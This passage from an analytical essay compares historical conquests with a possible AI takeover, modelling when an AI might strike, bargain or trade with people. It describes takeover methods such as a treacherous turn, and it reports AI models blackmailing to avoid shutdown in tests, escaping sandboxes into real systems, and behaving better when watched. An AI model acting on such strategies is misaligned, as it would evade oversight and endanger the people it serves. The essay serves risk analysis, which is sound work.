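Africa is harder to interpret. Malaria and other fevers killed huge numbers of Europeans there, and a Portuguese expedition up the Zambezi in the 1570s lost most of its men to disease. Kokotajlo argued that if sickness kept Europeans out, Africa is no evidence against his view of their technology and cunning. But African armies also defeated Europeans. In the 1690s the ruler Changamire Dombo drove the Portuguese off the Zimbabwe plateau. Many African states had iron weapons and cavalry, and some bought guns from Europeans, so the Portuguese had a smaller advantage there than the Spaniards had in Peru. As late as the 1870s, Europeans controlled only about a tenth of the continent.

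These failures are consistent with Kokotajlo's conclusion, because he claimed only that such conquests are occasionally possible. But they narrow what counts as "favorable circumstances". The conquistadors did best against states with a ruler they could seize, food stores they could live on and subjects who wanted a change, and did badly where people had time to learn from them.

### Why an AI might strike too early

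In his essay on competing conquerors, James Miller drew a more hopeful lesson from Cortés. Time was on Europe's side, so Spain could have waited and attacked Mexico with a larger army. But Cortés attacked early because another Spaniard might have got there first, and his force was so small that the Aztecs nearly destroyed it. Miller suggests that an AI with rivals might also attack before it was ready, and that people might then defeat it.

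Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of taking control now, and would have a 90% chance if it waited a year. During that year, however, another AI might take control first. If the probability of this is r, waiting gives the AI a chance of

0.9 × (1 − r)

If the AI waits, its chance of winning is lower than the 30% it has now whenever r is more than two-thirds. At r = 0.8, for example, waiting gives it only an 18% chance, so it does better to strike now, despite a 70% chance of losing. The rival could also be a newer model from the same company, since an AI that expected its developer to replace it would have the same reason to hurry.

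Miller adds that human allies would let a weaker AI attack sooner, and that such an AI might use terror to make people cooperate, as Cortés did. An AI with overwhelming power would not need to terrorize people.

The calculation assumes that an AI gains nothing if its rival wins and loses nothing by failing. If it could reach an agreement with its rivals, or had something to lose, it would have more reason to wait. Several AIs could also each attempt a takeover. If ten of them had a 30% chance each and people learned nothing in between, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 97%. An early failure therefore helps only if people recognise it as a takeover attempt and respond. They might mistake a clumsy attempt for a software fault or an ordinary cyberattack.

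It is also unclear how much the Aztecs would have gained by defeating Cortés. Miller thinks they had no realistic chance against a determined European campaign in the long run. The essay *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* says it is hard to know, even with centuries of hindsight, what Moctezuma should have done. Killing Cortés would have given the Aztecs more time, but it might also have brought a larger army.

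The same essay suggests that time is most useful to people who can reduce the other side's lead. The Māori of New Zealand bought firearms, built sophisticated fortifications and held off larger British forces several times. They still lost most of their land, but they kept more of it, and more political standing, than Aboriginal Australians did. People facing a hostile AI might likewise use other AI systems to defend themselves, if they could trust those systems.

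### How the methods could carry over

In 2026, Miller published a much longer catalogue of precedents, covering thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong. For takeover alone, his examples include the Norman conquest of England, the Manchu conquest of China, the East India Company, the Bolshevik revolution and Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, five days after its board dismissed him. The range is useful because few of these cases involved an epidemic. But Miller picked them because somebody gained power, so they cannot show how often such attempts succeed. They are most useful for suggesting how the conquistadors' methods might work in other settings.

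The first of those methods was to recruit local people. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers, rather than a war between people and robots. The side with the advisers wins, and the advisers end up in charge. Miller's Manchu example is similar. In 1644 rebels captured Beijing, and a Chinese general let the Manchu army through the Great Wall to help defeat them. The Manchus then took the throne and kept it until 1912. For an AI to gain power this way, some group would have to need its help badly and then be unable to dismiss it. Many governments and companies already want AI's help against their rivals, and none of them has to want an AI takeover for one to happen. So the danger depends mostly on whether they can still do without the AI once they have won.

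The conquistadors also seized the centre of command, as Pizarro did at Cajamarca. In a modern state, an AI might instead try to control the computer systems that carry orders, payments and information. In 1917 the Bolsheviks took Petrograd's telephone exchange, bridges and railway stations, and other parties failed to organise a response. But seizing the centre works only while people elsewhere obey it. In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin but gave up within five days because workers went on strike and civil servants refused to carry out their orders.

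Persuasion was harder for the conquistadors than it would be for AI. They spoke through interpreters and relied on threats, gifts and the claim that a powerful king would send more men. An AI could talk to millions of people at once in their own languages. Kokotajlo does not think an AI would need unlimited powers of persuasion. It might need only the kind of advantage over its opponents that Cortés had over his.

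Kokotajlo sees Cortés and Pizarro as precedents for a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to win. Pizarro's ambush surprised Atahualpa, who did not know what had happened to Moctezuma. People today know both stories and have discussed AI takeover for years, so the general idea would not surprise them, but they still might not know whether a particular AI is deceiving them or when it might act. Pizarro could copy Cortés, while an AI would be at a disadvantage because no AI has ever taken over a country. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this inexperience, which is possible, but the conquests provide no evidence for it.

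### What current AI can do

The clearest evidence about these methods concerns breaking into computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder network in every completed run. They found a way in without human help, although AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the designers had given this network stronger security and had not deliberately left an opening.

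According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. A small AI force with this ability could attack many organisations at once, which the conquistadors could not do.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in separate tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard but none in the top category. Even so, OpenAI wrote before the model's release that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of ability, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

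There is much less evidence about persuasion. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a model with its safety filters off tried to manipulate a real programmer during AISI's tests in July 2026. An attempt to deceive one person is little evidence that a model could win over a government or an army.

The network results measure what a model can do when told to attack, so they are not evidence that it would choose to, although AISI has separately reported unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulations. The tests also end when the model gets in, so they don't measure whether it could keep control when the owners can disconnect the system, restore it from backups or replace it. The Stuxnet computer worm, another of Miller's examples, secretly wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching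 uranium.

Governments can also prepare. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the test result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. To keep power for years, an AI would have to defeat such defences repeatedly while securing electricity, repairs and new equipment, all of which depend on people for now.

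## When the stronger side destroys, exploits or trades with the weaker

A stronger population does not always want a weaker one dead. The Spaniards wanted Andean labour and taxes, and many Andeans survived under their rule. British settlers in Tasmania, by contrast, wanted pasture, and within about thirty years they had killed or removed nearly all the Aboriginal people on the main island. If AI systems ever took control, what happened to people would depend partly on the systems' goals and on what people could offer or threaten.

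### Labour and land

The historian Patrick Wolfe, in *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006), distinguished colonies that depended on native labour from colonies that wanted only the land. Spaniards who held an encomienda or ran a mine at Potosí lost income when their workers died. Settlers who brought their own workers had no such loss to fear, and native people occupied the land they wanted. Wolfe saw the same difference in American ideas about race. A child born to an enslaved woman added to her owner's wealth, and Americans came to count anyone with any African ancestry as black. Native Americans had claims to land, and official rules tended to count fewer of their descendants as Native when families intermarried. Wolfe therefore used "elimination" to include removal and assimilation as well as killing.

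Between 3,000 and 15,000 Aboriginal people probably lived in Tasmania when the British arrived in 1803. The settlers had convicts to work for them. By 1824 there were about 12,600 colonists, and some 200,000 sheep grazed on Aboriginal hunting grounds. In the war that followed, colonists killed at least several hundred Aboriginal people, and Aboriginal people killed more than 200 colonists. A government agent then persuaded or forced about 200 survivors to move to Flinders Island, where disease killed most of them. By 1847 only 47 were left. The British government had not ordered this. In 1830 the colonial minister warned that the extinction of Aboriginal Tasmanians would leave an "indelible stain" on the government's reputation, but he was months away by sea and the settlers wanted the land. Some Aboriginal women had children with seal hunters on nearby islands, and about 30,000 Tasmanians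 identify as Aboriginal today.

Being useful only partly protects the weaker side. On Hispaniola, Spaniards worked the Taíno ruthlessly and then brought in enslaved Africans to replace them. In northern Australia, cattle ranchers relied on Aboriginal stockmen for generations and let their families stay on the land. After a tribunal ruled in 1966 that these men should get the same wages as white workers, many ranchers dismissed them and made their families leave. Fences and helicopters were already reducing the need for stockmen, so the ruling was not the only cause.

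| Place | What the newcomers wanted | Could they replace local workers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispaniola | Gold | Yes, with enslaved Africans | Taíno communities disappeared |
| Peru | Silver and taxes | Only in part | Subjugation and forced labour |
| Tasmania | Pasture | Yes, with convicts | Killing and removal |
| Northern Australia | Pasture and stockmen | Not until the 1960s | Many families stayed until then |

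These places also differed in disease and the number of settlers, among other things. But the comparison suggests that a population is safest while its rulers would lose a lot without it. AI systems still need people to build and repair their machines. If robots took over that work, people would be in a position more like that of the Tasmanians, at least wherever AI systems had a use for the land.

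### Rule acquired through trade

The English East India Company, founded in 1600, mainly traded during its first century and a half in India. It bought textiles in Bengal, the richest province of the Mughal empire, and paid for them largely in silver. In 1757 its commander Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, against perhaps 50,000. Much of the opposing army did not fight, because Clive had made a deal with one of its generals, Mir Jafar, and with Bengali bankers who wanted a new ruler.

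In 1765 the Mughal emperor, whom the Company had also defeated, gave it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It could now buy Bengali cloth with Bengali taxes instead of silver. Formally this was still trade, but Bengal as a whole got little in return. A famine in 1769–70 killed somewhere between one and ten million people. Although the Company needed its taxpayers alive, its governor, Warren Hastings, reported that it had collected more tax in 1771 than before the famine.

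The Company expanded partly by selling protection. From the 1790s many Indian rulers agreed to pay for Company troops in their territory and to let the Company control their foreign relations. They kept their thrones but came to depend on an army that the Company commanded. The ruler of Awadh, in northern India, could not keep up the payments and gave up about half his land in 1801. The Company annexed the rest in 1856.

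It also used a lot of violence, but it rarely had to fight all of India at once, because at each stage some Indians gained from dealing with it. An AI that managed a government's finances or defence could gain power in a similar way, through contracts that each made sense to the people who signed them.

### Why a deal can be better than war

War is costly even for the winner, so both sides should usually prefer a settlement that reflects their strength. The political scientist James Fearon set out this argument formally in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two sides are fighting over a prize worth 1, and the winner takes all of it. The stronger side wins with probability p, and war costs the stronger side c₁ and the weaker side c₂. On average, fighting is worth p − c₁ to the stronger side and 1 − p − c₂ to the weaker. Both therefore do better with any settlement that gives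 the stronger side a share between

p − c₁ and p + c₂

If the stronger side wins with probability 0.9 and war costs each side 0.1, this range runs from 0.8 to 1.0. The weaker side keeps at most a fifth. It may keep almost nothing, because fighting is worth nothing to it on average (0.1 − 0.1). The most it can keep depends on the stronger side's chance of winning and the stronger side's costs:

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Stronger side's cost of war | Most the weaker side can keep |
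|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 60% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 20% |
| 90% | 0.3 | 40% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 11% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 2% |

The weaker side can thus improve its position, even with no hope of winning, by increasing what the stronger side would lose in a war. But if an AI could win easily and with few losses, the risk of war would give it almost no reason to leave people anything.

A tiny share of the available resources might still be enough for people to survive. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that could use the rest would give up very little by leaving the planet alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to this argument in 2024 that a billionaire will not give a stranger $77 just because it is less than a billionth of his fortune. He is right that an AI would need some reason to make even a small sacrifice, such as a slight concern for people or a small risk in attacking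 them.

### Why deals break down

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational enemies might fight even if a peaceful settlement always exists. One is that each side may know something about its own strength that the other does not, and have a reason to bluff. In his example, two sides can divide $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it. With even odds, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If both are certain they will win, each demands at least $80 and no division can satisfy them. An AI that hid its abilities, or people who overestimated their control over it, could cause this kind of mistake.

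Fearon's other reason is that a side whose power is growing cannot commit to keeping today's terms. Suppose people would have an 80% chance of defeating an AI now but only a 10% chance in ten years, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the value at stake by fighting. Fighting now is worth 70% of that value to people. If they wait, they can expect at most 20%, and nothing if the AI dictates the terms. The AI would promise them more to avoid a war it would probably lose, but in ten years nobody could make it keep the promise. It could offer them everything in the meantime, but that would be enough only if those ten years accounted for at least 70% of the value at stake. People would therefore have a reason to attack first, even though a lasting agreement would be better for both sides.

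In this model, the declining side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, whether or not it expects an attack. The stronger side can also break an agreement as soon as it has what it wanted, as Pizarro did after Atahualpa paid his ransom.

Peace is even harder to keep when attacking first gives an advantage. If an AI would win 90% of the time by attacking first but only 60% if people attacked first, it would need at least 80% of the prize to hold back. People would hold back only if the AI got no more than 70%, so no division would keep both sides from attacking.

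Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid a preventive war by giving away part of its new strength. An AI might do the same by leaving people in control of its chips or power supply, but that would work only if people could check that it had no other chips or power sources.

### What human work would be worth

Trade can give the stronger side a reason to keep the peace, provided the weaker side has something to sell. People could have something to sell even to an AI that is better than them at everything. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour but charges $300. The lawyer saves money by hiring him, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. The accountant has a comparative advantage, meaning he gives up less than she does by doing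 the work.

Suppose an AI can make either 100 units of X or 50 units of Y in a day, and a person can make one unit of either. The AI gives up 2 X for each Y it makes, while the person gives up only 1 X. If the person makes a Y and trades it to the AI for 1.5 X, the person ends the day with 1.5 X instead of 1, and the AI ends up with half an X more than if it had made the Y itself. Both would gain just as much if the AI were a thousand times more productive at both tasks.

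But if a person needs 3 X a day to live, 1.5 X is not enough. Bargaining cannot raise it to 3 X, because the AI will never give more than 2 X for something it can make itself by giving up 2 X. Comparative advantage means both sides can gain from trade, but it does not guarantee that either will have enough to live on. A person might have needed less than 1 X a day before the AI arrived, and then needed more because AI systems were bidding for the same land and energy.

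Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this problem. An AI can copy itself, so it is likely to be limited by chips or energy rather than time. If it is short of chips, it can hire people and pay them in energy, since people do not need advanced chips to live. If it is short of energy, feeding people uses up the resource it needs most, and it would do better to take over the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They think a more capable AI might escape that shortage by inventing better power sources. That is plausible, but the AI might also find new uses for the extra energy.

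Horses show what can happen to workers whose upkeep costs more than their work is worth. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, as tractors and lorries replaced them. Horses could still pull a plough, but machines had reduced the value of that work below the cost of their pasture. Horses also had no property or votes with which to protect themselves, and people controlled their breeding.

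Owning property can make up the difference. If the person in the example owns 2% of the AI, they receive 2 X a day on top of the 1.5 X from trade, and the total of 3.5 X is enough to live on. With 3%, they would not need to work. People who owned enough land and energy could also ignore the AI and go on trading with each other. The AI's 100 X a day could support 33 people, so the problem in this example is who owns the output. The poorer half of the world's population owns only about 2% of its wealth, according to the *World Inequality Report 2022*, so most people would need a share from somebody else.

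Property also has to be secure. In 1887 the United States began dividing Native American reservations into private plots and selling much of the remaining land to settlers. Many Native Americans who received plots then lost them through debt, taxes or fraud. Native American landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, and most of these losses were legal under laws that Native Americans had not written.

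### Whether AI would prefer to compromise

Matthew Barnett, who disputed Kokotajlo's account of the conquistadors, also doubts that AI systems would choose violence. In a comment on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he argued that war is wasteful and risky, and that an AI could get most of what it wanted by selling its labour and buying things. Because other AI systems would resist a violent takeover if it threatened their aims, he expects any great war to be between mixed alliances of people and AIs. He adds that people already live among powerful strangers who do not share their values and who rarely try to conquer them.

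Erich Grunewald replied that all this was also true of the Neanderthals. Violence was costly for *Homo sapiens* too, trade might have been safer, and no single leader controlled the species, yet the Neanderthals died out. Barnett answered that this shows only that a less intelligent population sometimes disappears, not that a more intelligent one will by default destroy any population with different values. He also said the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent is rather weak.

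Barnett's answer is right about what one extinction can prove, but Grunewald's example reveals a gap in the original argument. Neanderthals could have disappeared through competition, small numbers or interbreeding without *Homo sapiens* choosing war over peace. No band could have made an agreement on behalf of all the others and kept it for thousands of years. Even when violence would bring heavy losses, a population can still die out from nonviolent causes. Barnett's comparison with human strangers is also weaker than it looks, because most people live under laws and among others of similar strength. Where one side was much stronger and no court restrained it, as in Tasmania, violence was common.

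In the same discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt said a peaceful takeover would still worry him, because AI systems that had lawfully acquired nearly everything might decide that people used too many resources, reduce their rights and leave a small population in something like a nature reserve. Barnett thinks a peaceful takeover would not be very bad in itself, since the AIs' lives might be as rich as human ones. They disagree partly about whose future matters, and historical precedent cannot settle that question.

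*We don't trade with ants*, by Katja Grace (2023) of AI Impacts, responds to the common argument that advanced AI would not trade with people, just as people do not trade with ants. Grace argues that ants have plenty to offer, such as cleaning pipes, finding leaks and chasing away other insects. She estimates that a million ants would eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5. People cannot hire ants because they cannot tell ants what to do or get ants to keep a promise. An AI could talk to people, so this obstacle would not exist. Even people with no special skills could agree to move out of the way, which might save an AI the trouble of fighting them.

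Grace corrects the usual explanation of why people and ants do not trade, but her example also depends on ants needing few resources. A person eats as much as hundreds of thousands of ants and needs housing and medicine too. Grace concedes that AI systems will probably be able to do everything people can at some point. From then on, whether people's work is worth the resources needed to support them matters more than their ability to communicate.

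### Giving AI legal rights

Salib and Goldstein propose a way to make trade more attractive than war. Under current law, companies own their AI systems and can delete or retrain any that develop unwanted goals. An AI that can plan ahead would have a reason to resist, which would give people more reason to shut it down. In their model of this conflict, humans and the AI each get a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks. If one attacks alone, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

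A contract not to fight would be useless because an attack might leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead want AIs to have the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages. A person could then trade computing time to an AI for a vaccine design, and a court could enforce the deal. If each side gains 3 from every trade, a side would gain more from 1,667 trades than the 5,000 it would get from a surprise attack.

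That total treats distant trades as being worth as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more trades are needed. This is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth a fraction d of the one before, an endless series is worth

3/(1 − d)

This exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, peace is worth more than a surprise attack if each side discounts the future by less than about 20% a year. With one trade a week, the limit is about 3%. An AI that expected people to replace it soon might discount the future much more steeply.

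Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces conflict. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence, and in an experiment, Israelis who received shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These studies concern people who could not simply take over the other side. The East India Company held property and made contracts for 150 years before it conquered Bengal, and trade gave it the money and contacts to do so. The company also had its own army, whereas Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight.

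Salib and Goldstein expect rights to help only with AIs of moderate power. People can control weaker AIs without granting them rights, and an AI that could defeat people with almost no losses would have no reason to respect a contract. But a moderately powerful AI might use its earnings to become overwhelmingly powerful. This is Fearon's problem of the growing side again. Their restrictions are meant to prevent this, so the proposal depends on people being able to detect and punish violations.

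### Losing influence without a fight

People could also lose control without any AI attacking them or planning to take over. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and markets serve people partly because they need them. Workers receive about 60% of national income in the United States and spend much of it on things they want. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them reasons to provide schools and extend the vote. If AI did most of this work better, companies and governments that kept people in charge would lose out to those that did not. Strikes would achieve less, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies would need its citizens less.

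Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the first, people might stay rich, or become richer, while most of the economy served other purposes. They compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, which now have better tools for art and communication but little influence over the states around them. In the second, worse outcome, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until people could not afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

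States that live on oil revenue give a rough test of the claim about taxes. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, compares future governments with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says most people there live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly comfortably but have little say in government. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and is still a strong one. These cases suggest that a state that does not need its citizens' taxes can still look after them, but that citizens' political rights are more secure if they had those rights before the oil revenue arrived.

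*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes AI-run corporations with human owners, replies that people will still be able to vote, regulate AI and redistribute its profits. The history of the East India Company gives this some support, since Parliament tightened its control over the Company from 1773 and took over its government of India in 1858. But this gave Indians no vote in how Britain ruled them. Legal control over a powerful organisation most helps those who can make and enforce the law, so a vote would protect people only while officials, police and machines carried out what they voted for.

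Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe people sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He points out that these accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that could slow it, such as protest and political movements. People may also react to what they expect AI to do, just as customers can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they expect it to fail. Serious conflict might therefore begin well before AI could replace most workers.

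This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or inevitable. But resistance does not always succeed, and Kulveit and colleagues explain why it might become harder. Strikes and boycotts work by withholding something others need, so people would have the best chance of changing course while the economy still depended on them.

Savings are one form of that dependence. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy in which workers' savings help pay for the machines that replace them. It defines "breakaway" as the point when savings from the income of capital and AI labour can cover all the investment needed to continue automation. Before then, falling wages could slow automation by reducing the money available to invest. Afterwards, automation could continue even if workers had nothing left to save, and only people who owned some of the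 capital would still help finance it.

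## How AI differs from a rival species or an invading society

Companies build AI systems, choose what to train them on and test them before selling them. Neither the Neanderthals nor the Incas had any such influence over the newcomers they met. That influence could lower the risk a great deal, but only if training reliably gives an AI the character its developer wants.

### A rival that people design

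The nearest historical precedent is probably the slave army of medieval Egypt. Its sultans bought boys from the steppes north of the Black Sea and trained them as elite cavalry, the Mamluks, who owed their position to their master. The Mamluks of Sultan al-Salih Ayyub served him well. In 1250, a few months after he died, they murdered his son and heir, who had been promoting his own followers over them. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517. Their training had made them loyal to al-Salih but not to his successor.

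AI developers have much finer control than the sultans had, because they can alter a model directly and test it as often as they like. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the character it wants them to have. Anthropic acknowledges there that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the description.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues measured how much training can change an AI's behavior. They used older Claude models that sometimes behaved badly in invented dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing in very similar dilemmas reduced this only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. It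 fell to about zero after training on a small set of conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, even though these conversations looked nothing like the test.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score without improving behaviour in separate audits. A developer who relied on that method would fix very little of the bad behaviour and could no longer rely on the test to detect it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical final training could still adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand.

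Developers are getting better at correcting faults they already know about. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI systems devised training methods that reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception, and did better than 28 experienced human researchers. But existing tests could measure all ten. Lindsey is less encouraging about other failures, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, a weakness the Mamluks' loyalty shared.

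In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of dangerous misbehaviour by its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. The rating had been "very low" until that summer, when Anthropic learned that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the previous version. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the low rating. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a program away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

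These results are hard to interpret because the model often recognises when it is being tested. Readings of its internal state suggested that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. The improvement in the sandbox tests may be real, but some of it could be because the model behaves better when it thinks it is being observed.

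Outsiders also cannot examine the strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on Axios interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Anonymous accounts are difficult to check, and worried people are more likely to contact a reporter, but the companies' replies give little reason to dismiss these accounts. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

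These accounts are compatible with good results from released models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), the Anthropic researcher evhub judged most current models fairly well aligned but was very worried about later ones. The ability to design a rival is an advantage the Neanderthals lacked, but it will shrink if models improve faster than the methods for training and checking them.

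### What an AI would want

The conquistadors wanted gold, land and status, and many had gone into debt to join an expedition. Bands of *Homo sapiens* had to feed their children. An AI has no such needs. The online critic of Yampolskiy's colonial comparison concludes that AI has no goals except those of its users, because it produces nothing without a prompt.

A language model does nothing until somebody runs it. But people now use models as agents, with a program that feeds the result of each step back to the model and prompts it for the next. A single instruction can start many hours of work, and it rarely specifies how to do every part.

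In several incidents in 2026, AI models entered the systems of real organisations, although nobody had asked them to. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* then reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three other organisations, and the company later found a fourth case. In all four of Anthropic's cases, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so it may not have understood that the systems were real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found nothing else as serious, though in most of them the model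 probably had no way to reach a real system.

The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access while testing its hacking ability with its usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames its own poor security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task. Neither fault requires a desire for power. The model acted this way in pursuit of an assigned task, much as soldiers can burn a town for a cause that means little to them.

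There is also a general argument that an AI with almost any goal would find power useful. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Shutdown leads to one of them, and an AI that keeps running can choose among the other nine. For an AI with a random goal, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so nine times out of ten it does better by avoiding shutdown. Money and computing power are useful for the same reason, since they let the AI choose among more outcomes.

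Developers try to train models that accept correction, rather than choosing their goals at random, and an AI whose task ends within hours has little to gain from conquest. The calculation is a good reason to worry about an AI whose training has gone wrong, but we can't use it to estimate how often that will happen.

The absence of human drives therefore lowers the risk, except that human greed has limits. After Pizarro's men divided Atahualpa's ransom, some of them took their shares home to Spain and retired from conquest. An AI instructed to maximise a company's profits would keep seeking more unless somebody had told it when to stop.

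### Natural selection and domestication

AI systems might become selfish even if no developer intended it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection can work on any population whose members vary, pass on their traits and differ in how successful they are. AI systems vary because companies adapt them to different jobs. They pass on their traits when developers copy them or build new versions from old ones, and the most useful systems spread.

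In Hendrycks's example, some companies tell their AI never to break the law, while others tell it never to get caught. The second instruction leaves the AI more options, so it will sometimes earn more. Competitors copy what works and check it less and less, because checking costs money. Over many versions, the systems in use become better at deceiving people, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown. Hendrycks calls such systems "selfish", meaning that they pursue their own interests with little regard for people, which they can do without having feelings.

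A small model shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose 1% of AI systems are ruthless, and companies copy them 10% more often than careful ones in each generation. Developers also detect and withdraw a share q of the ruthless ones each time. After n generations, the ratio of ruthless to careful systems is

(1/99) × (1.1 × (1 − q))^n

and the ruthless systems make up these shares of the total:

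| Ruthless systems caught per generation | After 50 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 99% |
| 5% | 8% | 45% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.002% | Under 0.001% |

Catching just over 9% of ruthless systems in each generation is enough to stop their spread. If companies copied ruthless systems twice as often as careful ones, developers would have to catch half of the ruthless ones.

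The table supports the main reply to Hendrycks, which is that people do the selecting. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Wild wolves had to look after themselves, but dog breeders could favour obedience. Selective breeding can work quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes from fur farms and let only the tamest reproduce. The tamest class of pups, which sought out human company, made up 18% of the total after ten generations and 35% after twenty.

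Domestication also shows how selection can go wrong. Bulldog breeders wanted flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. Doctors and farmers unintentionally selected for resistant bacteria by using antibiotics. AI companies want high scores, and Mills reports that more capable models get better at cheating to achieve them in training, even if that means bypassing safety rules.

The greatest difficulty is that breeders can select only for what they can see. Belyaev's foxes could hardly have faked tameness for ten generations, but a ruthless AI system might behave well whenever it detected a test. It would then escape withdrawal, and its numbers would grow as in the top row of the table.

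Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about the risk from AI systems that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision. As long as humans supervise their reproduction, selection lowers the risk if buyers and regulators can recognise good conduct and reward it, but raises it if companies race each other and nobody can tell a well-behaved system from a deceptive one.

### Dependence on people

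Pizarro's men could live off the food they found in Peru, whereas an AI needs chips from a few highly specialised factories, a constant supply of electricity and people to repair its equipment. In 2024 Meta reported on 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors. Faults in the processors or their memory interrupted the work 220 times, which is equivalent to about 9% of the processors failing each year. Many of them probably worked again after a restart. But if they had all been permanent losses and nobody had replaced them, the share left after ten years would have been

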